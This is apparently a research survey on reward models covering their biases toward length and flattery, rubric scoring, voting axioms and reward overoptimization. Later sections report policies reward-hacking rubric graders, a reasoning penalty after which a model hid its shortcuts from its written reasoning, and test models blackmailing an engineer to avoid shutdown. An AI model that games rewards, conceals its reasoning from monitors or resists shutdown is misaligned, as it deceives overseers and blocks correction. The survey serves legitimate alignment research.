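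They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the difference appears only in the policy's answers after training. Telling the two apart requires examining those answers and tracking several features at once. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found this evidence reported for none of them.

### Five biases in edited answers

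Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the logic of a perturbation test to five features of answers. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by making it longer but changing nothing else. Because any rewrite by a language model also leaves traces of the model's style, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

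The table shows how often four reward models, on average, preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature added | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| List format | 89.5% | about as often |
| Flattery | a little under 50% | about 50% |

People liked lists as much as the models did, so preferring a format isn't necessarily an error. Flattery misled language models used as judges more than it misled the reward models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

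Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of individual pairs on average. This figure is less meaningful for length than it seems, because their data on annotator agreement imply that all three annotators made the same choice on only about one length pair in six, no more than random votes would produce. People leaned towards the shorter version overall but didn't agree on when the longer one was better, so no model could have matched them closely. The longer versions also sometimes add information. In the published example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol.

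The training data partly explain the biases. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training set was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. To reduce the biases, the researchers trained the models further on new pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version 15 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. For lists and flattery, which the models had not been overrating, disagreement rose slightly.

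Reward models undervalue hedging, the opposite of their bias toward flattery. In tests by Fein and colleagues, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing a direction from the network reduced this bias but did not work well for flattery, which seems to depend on too many features of the context for one direction to capture.

### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

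*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the 28 kinds of alteration should not change which answer is better. The table gives accuracy before and after the alterations for three of the ten models. The first two output a score, while the Critic is a language model that names the better answer.

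| Change | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Add "and true is true" or similar | 92% → 85% | 85% → 79% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Swap the answer formats in maths | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

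The maths result exposes a flaw in the original benchmark, where the final number was always in a box in correct solutions and under the heading "Answer" in wrong ones. Swapping the two formats lowered Skywork 8B's score by 22 points, so part of its high score came from recognising the box. The losses from paraphrasing are harder to interpret, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning.

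Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, by adding a term to the loss:

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

where s is the human rating and α was 10. This resembles the axiomatic training of neural rankers in 2019, with a demand for equal scores in place of a required order. On RewardBench's difficult conversations, accuracy on altered inputs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Training on paraphrases also helped with other alterations, such as added text that the model had been told to ignore. On safety prompts, however, accuracy on altered inputs fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

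Robustness of this kind is distinct from accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that some models that score a robot's movements against a written instruction were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded, while others were consistently wrong.

### Training on causes of quality

Most of these remedies require developers to know which bias they are looking for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that starts instead from the qualities that should matter. A language model lists these qualities for each question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

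To teach the model what to ignore, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is now any use, so length, format and tone shouldn't decide between them. For such a pair with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a difference of 1 and 1.55 for a difference of 3. Before training, the researchers discard the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles with confidence.

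A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the Bradley–Terry loss reached 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety prompts, and it was 3.3 points behind on difficult conversations. In a version of the model that compares two answers directly, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 alterations from reWordBench. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original inputs to the altered ones, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so its advantage on altered inputs came largely from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

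Srivastava and colleagues got better results by adding tied pairs to the quality edits than by training on the quality edits alone, but they did not test tied pairs alone. In the 2019 experiments on rankers, a rule against padding did harm when added alone, so combining tied pairs with quality edits may matter here too.

### Constraints for answers

Several of these tests amount to constraints like the 2004 retrieval constraints. Here, y + z means answer y with text z added at the end.

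| Constraint | Formal version | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition doesn't raise the score | r(x, y + y) ≤ r(x, y) | expanded answers, but no exact copies |
| Irrelevant additions don't raise it | r(x, y + z) ≤ r(x, y) | expanded answers; vacuous text added to both answers |
| Rewording changes nothing | r(x, ỹ) = r(x, y) | paraphrases in reWordBench |
| Missing content, once added, raises it | r(x, y + z) > r(x, y) | truncated answers, for judges only |

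The repetition rule forbids a higher score for a duplicated text, while LNC2 forbids a lower one. Reward models use more than word counts, so there is little reason to keep LNC2 for answers.

Researchers have tested rewording most thoroughly, but mainly by checking whether two answers keep their order, not whether each keeps its score. The rule on irrelevant additions is easy to test strictly by adding an unrelated sentence to only one answer, as MacAvaney and colleagues did with passages. reWordBench instead adds empty phrases to the prompt and both answers, so a model that gave every padded answer an extra point would pass.

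## Conflicting principles and disagreeing judges in reward models, 2024 to 2026

A reward model that ignores padding and flattery still has to choose between answers when its principles conflict, for example when one answer is more honest and the other is kinder. The people or models judging the answers may also disagree, even when they apply the same principle. Developers therefore need ways to combine both the criteria and the judges' votes.

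### Setting written values against each other

A model specification is a developer's detailed document on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for conflicts that such documents leave unresolved. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, the user wants a punchy paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also produced two variants of each request, in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After discarding failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

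Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and each answer was scored on both values from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which six scores of 5 and six of 2 would just reach. In a subset of 300,000 distinct scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in over 220,000, and most models diverged in over 70,000.

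Different companies' models follow different specifications, so these figures don't show a fault in any one specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer failed if it broke the specification or its compliance was unclear.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
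|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat a scenario where all five answers fail as a likely fault in the specification, since at least one of several varied answers should be acceptable. Such scenarios were more common when the models disagreed, but so were failures of every kind. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five answers failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the bottom row's sample. Disagreement therefore mainly predicts that some model will fail. Even in the bottom row, at least one answer passed in about 95% of scenarios, so requests with no acceptable answer seem rare, even though the researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict.

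The principles can conflict when a request for risky information could come from a legitimate researcher. Refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions", and answering fully breaks the safety rules. The principles also have gaps. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Every answer counted as compliant, so a reward based only on compliance would not favour the more helpful ones.

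The three judges also interpreted the specification differently. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted an answer that left them out because it contained nothing false, while Claude marked the omission as inaccurate. Clearer wording could settle this kind of disagreement, but it can't reconcile people who want different things.

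### Sums, vetoes and overall judgments

A reward is a single number, so a method that scores criteria separately must also combine the scores, and how it combines them can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric has four criteria: advice to call an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0), instructions for what to do while waiting, possible causes, and questions for the doctor (0.7 each). Answer A meets the first two criteria, and Answer B meets all but the first.

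| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.68 | B |
| Groups: ambulance and wait; causes and questions | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Veto if an essential item is missing | 0.55 | 0 | A |

As in the sodium bicarbonate example, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an essential item by satisfying less important ones. Grouping awards points for a group of items only if the answer satisfies all of them. A veto sets the whole score to zero. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a veto if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a veto for answers that fall into a listed pitfall. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of how criteria depend on each other, so that an answer doesn't earn full credit for a step whose prerequisite it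 missed.

With a veto, one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion reduces a good answer's score to zero. If two essential criteria contradict each other, as assuming good intentions and avoiding risk sometimes do, every answer scores zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results when a judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score than when they used a weighted sum of scores on each criterion. The judge can weigh the criteria differently in each case, but developers can't see how it weighed them. Gunjal and colleagues consider the weighted sum easier to interpret and say the choice depends on the application.

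*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these methods on the same medical criteria. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Under a weighted sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points.

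They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each reward and graded it on physicians' criteria held out of training. The policy scored 26.0 with the weighted sum, 34.9 with the same criteria grouped and 36.7 with an overall mark. Changing the weights within the sum gave 25.3, so how the criteria were combined mattered much more than their weights. But before training, the model scored 54.1, so its score fell with every method. In science, where the criteria asked for whole derivations, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points.

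Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that even equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Their judge scores an answer on each criterion by log P(yes) − log P(no). They define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score of answers that satisfy it and the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 30 for "gives a deadline" and 10 for "is tactful", meeting the deadline criterion adds three times as much to an unweighted sum. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains on one data set averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

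Fan and colleagues found that limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better than the obvious remedy of rescaling the scores to make all gains equal. Rescaling reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly, with answers that satisfied more criteria always above those that satisfied fewer, from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to calculate the gains. This was partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

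### Two axioms for combining votes

When annotators disagree about which answer is better, training a reward model resembles counting votes. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) therefore tested reward model training against two axioms from social choice theory. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that r(a) > r(b) if every annotator prefers answer a to answer b. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking, but only when the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking without cycles.

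Unlike TFC1, neither axiom refers to what a text contains. Both take the verdicts from the voters and only regulate how to combine them.

Standard training can break majority consistency even if the model can give each answer any score. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by their Borda count, the number of times voters rank an option above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Minimising the loss gives red a score about 0.3 higher than blue's, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

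That result isn't obviously wrong, since two people like blue least and nobody likes red least. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. If two groups want different things, the axiom can make the outcome switch completely when one group passes 50%, even though a compromise might be better. The axiom may also seldom apply to large groups. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, if annotators' preferences can take any form, the probability of a majority cycle rapidly approaches one as the number of annotators grows.

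Pareto optimality is much harder to argue against. Bradley–Terry training satisfies it if the scores are unrestricted, but real reward models can't give every answer an arbitrary score.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds the results. If training changes only those weights, the reward is linear. Ge and colleagues proved that an optimally fitted linear reward can violate both axioms, even if each voter's preferences are linear and the data include every comparison. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss, the margin loss and other convex losses.

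Suppose answers have only two features, length and an accuracy score out of 100. Annotators 1 and 2 consider one accuracy point worth 15 words. Annotator 3 simply prefers shorter answers.

| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Value to annotators 1 and 2 | Rank for annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 | 60 | 1,500 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Q | 400 | 70 | 1,450 | 3 | 0.56 |
| R | 100 | 50 | 850 | 2 | 0 |
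| S | 90 | 51 | 855 | 1 | −0.01 |

All three annotators prefer S to R. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over their choices on all six pairs gives weights of 0.00158 per word and 0.00455 per accuracy point (the table sets R's reward to zero). An accuracy point is now worth about three words. S has one more accuracy point than R but ten fewer words, so R scores higher. Scoring R above S breaks Pareto optimality. It also breaks majority consistency, because two of the three annotators rank the answers P, Q, S, R.

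The annotators disagree on the other five pairs. On a disputed pair, a large difference in reward raises the loss because it makes the minority's choices very improbable under the model, so training keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, with common comparisons and those between very different answers having the most influence over how it is spent. R and S are so similar that reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss. The proof by Ge and colleagues uses the same idea, with three answers and a near-copy of each.

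Linear rules that count only which answer the majority prefers in each pair can secure majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that all such rules break Pareto optimality in some cases. They proposed a better rule that fills the ranking from the top, favouring answers that win the most majority contests. It allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, so they are compatible, whereas the eight axioms for diversifying search results reportedly are not. The rule assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each voter's own ranking.

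### Whether larger models or better data help

Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether a more flexible reward model would solve the problem. They treat each principle as a voter, so a model that violates Pareto optimality could score an answer below one that is less helpful and more toxic. They proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms. Neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more can still violate Pareto optimality if their weights have a suitable limit.

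In the proof for polynomials, Hollender and Kraiczy start with two answers at the same point and place others around them, eight in total for degree 2. They choose the positions so that a simple linear function gives all the answers their best possible scores and no other polynomial of that degree does. They then move one of the first two answers slightly, in a direction that every voter likes but that lowers the linear function's score. The best polynomial changes only a little, so it still ranks that pair wrongly.

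Nobody has proved this for the deep networks that developers use as reward models, though Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In their proofs, they also fix the size of the model first and then choose answers that it cannot score correctly, so a larger model might score those answers correctly. The theorems show that violations are possible but do not show that they are common.

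Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, and at least two voters want different things. Majority consistency can still fail. Developers can rescale the differences to equal size, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

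*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* describes a method that adds a separate correction, called slack, to each answer's linear score and finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can't rank the middle answer first, but with a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for that answer, the scores become 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts it first.

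The researchers tested this on groups of five people who had each ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. For 500 such groups, the total slack was about 0.002. If the features had been useless, reproducing the rankings would have required a total slack of up to 0.02, so the linear part accounted for most of the fit.

Slack is specific to each answer, so it can't help score new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it ranks incorrectly. Used without slack, its linear reward reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences, compared with 2.2% and 22.7% for a linear reward trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers measured these errors on the same rankings they used for fitting, with 768 features for 2,000 statements, so the figures don't show that the method would do better on new answers.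 They suggest that ordinary training seldom reverses a unanimous preference in practice, even with a linear reward.

### Mistakes that all the voters share

Enforcing Pareto optimality can restore a unanimous preference that training has reversed, but it can't correct a mistake that every annotator makes. If all the annotators prefer a padded answer, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to prefer it too, while a rule against rewarding irrelevant additions forbids this. No reward model can satisfy both, so developers have to decide which takes priority.

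Rules about content, by contrast, can stop a reward model from favouring padding even if every annotator likes it, but they can't settle a real difference in what people want. In the example with four answers, annotator 3 wants 90 words and the other two prefer 600. A rule against irrelevant additions doesn't determine whose preference should prevail if all 600 words are relevant.

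## What happens when a model is trained against written principles, 2022 to 2026

Length corrections and voting rules apply to answers that already exist. But a policy trained on a reward model's scores produces new answers that score well, much as web authors stuffed pages with keywords once search engines counted them.

The policy has advantages over a spammer. It receives the score itself, whereas a spammer sees only where a page ranks. It often receives scores for 16 answers to the same prompt, and training repeats this for hundreds of steps, while the students in Raifer and colleagues' competition had just eight rounds to improve their texts. A trick that works on one prompt can also spread to all the others, because the same network writes every answer.

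Unlike search engines, developers can stop training, read the policy's answers, go back to an earlier version, or change the reward and start again. But first they have to notice that the answers have stopped improving, and the reward may keep rising anyway.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward can rise before quality suffers. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

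They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

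Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gold score of 1.0, the highest possible. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a score of 0.75. The gold score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak's d under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times the peak's d under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

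Random errors in the proxy wouldn't normally produce such a fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra proxy point would still add half a gold point on average. The fall therefore suggests that the policy was exploiting systematic errors.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. Like stopping early, the KL penalty kept the policy from going too far but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

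The same pattern appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those policies' GPT-4-judged win rates. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, so developers need to know how much optimization a given amount of data allows.

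### Points for criteria the answer didn't meet

A rubric defines quality in more detail than a set of preferences does, which might make it harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

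Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn points and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader during training | Agreement with panel (medical, science) | New points rejected, medical | New points rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

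The rise under the weak grader may overstate the growth in exploitation, because once real improvements run out, a grader's random mistakes will make up more of the new points even if the policy isn't exploiting them. Results on the medical benchmark HealthBench are firmer evidence. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. The problem also appeared in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the share of rejected points again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

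Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded points by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, the grader might accept an answer that gave only a starting dose when the criterion also required the point at which to reduce it. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, such as a reason for its advice. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or an answer that was only on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

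Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall with different policies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check its answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, its score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

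Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur in so many rubrics that one template can earn those points on every prompt. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Performance fell most on criteria that required real content, such as a comparison or an account of limitations.

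That is an argument for more specific criteria, but specific criteria also fail if the grader checks only the topic or accepts half of what they require. Neither study varied only the criteria's specificity, so they don't settle whether it helps.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

In ordinary training, a grader has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. So in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases themselves. They gave each answer an ordinary rubric score and added 0.5 if it had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on an instruction-following data set and another on HealthBench.

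The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and calculated an odds ratio. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. These are the results for instruction following:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
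|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Across all six settings, the policy tended to exploit features early when they correlated with good answers. This is probably because ordinary training on good answers also makes those features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often and learns from it sooner. In the two settings without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to come across.

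Rewarding self-praise could greatly reduce performance. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests a problem for axioms. A useful axiom identifies a feature that usually accompanies quality, just as relevant documents usually contain the query words. If Wang and colleagues are right, a policy will exploit these same features soonest when a grader overvalues them.

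### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy's answers to medical questions before and after training with the stronger grader. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric.

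The trained policy's answers became much longer during training and contained more false claims. On a seven-point scale, the policy lost 2.91 points for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness, and gained only on completeness, by 1.07. The judges without a rubric may therefore have disliked more than the length of the answers.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that tested whether claims were true or forbade something unwanted. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A ranking function that rewarded query words and did little to penalize padding would have the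 same weakness, because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

This explanation rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with more negative criteria, which would test it directly.

### Dropping criteria at random, or stopping in time

Yang and colleagues tried to make templates less rewarding by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but any given criterion may be missing. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

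| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped at each step, the science score still ended 16.4 points below its peak. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked somewhat better, because no near-copy remained to reward the same trick. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical score was slightly lower than with the full rubric.

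Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers worsened results, with a medical average of 27.0 late in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Stopping training early would have helped more than any of these changes. The science policy trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average of the best version with dropped criteria. Picking the best checkpoint after the fact inflates the peak score slightly, but not by ten points. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising and scoring with Claude costs 20 times as much per token as scoring with GPT-4o-mini.

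Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to compute. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric, but under the weak grader it stopped shrinking midway through training. In all four main runs, the signal had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it.

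### Compared with ordinary preference models

That signal and a list of wrongly awarded points both require written criteria. An ordinary preference model has none, so it is harder to find out what the policy has exploited.

There is also some evidence that principles make the reward harder to exploit. In the RLBFF experiments, wrong answers that looked impressive misled the principle-reading reward model less often than the conventional one, and the policy trained with principles also did better. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong grader, their medical policy kept improving on HealthBench to the end of training, whereas the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell.

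These comparisons are indirect. The RLBFF policies differed in more than their use of principles, and the researchers compared them only after training. Gao and colleagues used different models and tasks, and removed the KL penalty. A fairer test would train the same policy once on each kind of reward and score both runs with the same outside judge until well past their peaks.

### A penalty on written reasoning

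Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch shortcuts that the answer alone wouldn't reveal. This works only while the model has no incentive to leave the shortcuts out of its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well during training.

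Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the penalty's effects in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words associated with them, fell by 61%. But solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics typical of shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, those words stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

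If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The penalty changed what the model wrote far more than how it behaved. A developer who adds "don't plan shortcuts" to a rubric and applies it to the reasoning could get the same result and lose a way of detecting the shortcuts.

### Examples with and without reasons

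Developers can teach principles to the policy instead of using them to score answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after models had misbehaved in earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

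| Added training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |

Training on thousands of correct decisions in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. A language model selected the examples for the second row by checking that the assistant behaved well. Selecting them by the scores of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. Adding reasons made a large difference to the test results, but training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

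Training on the advice examples matched the best of these results on the test and did better in an automated audit. The examples contained about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of dilemmas, and they resembled the test much less because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. As the last step in making the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

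Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were examples of how to act in the test. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

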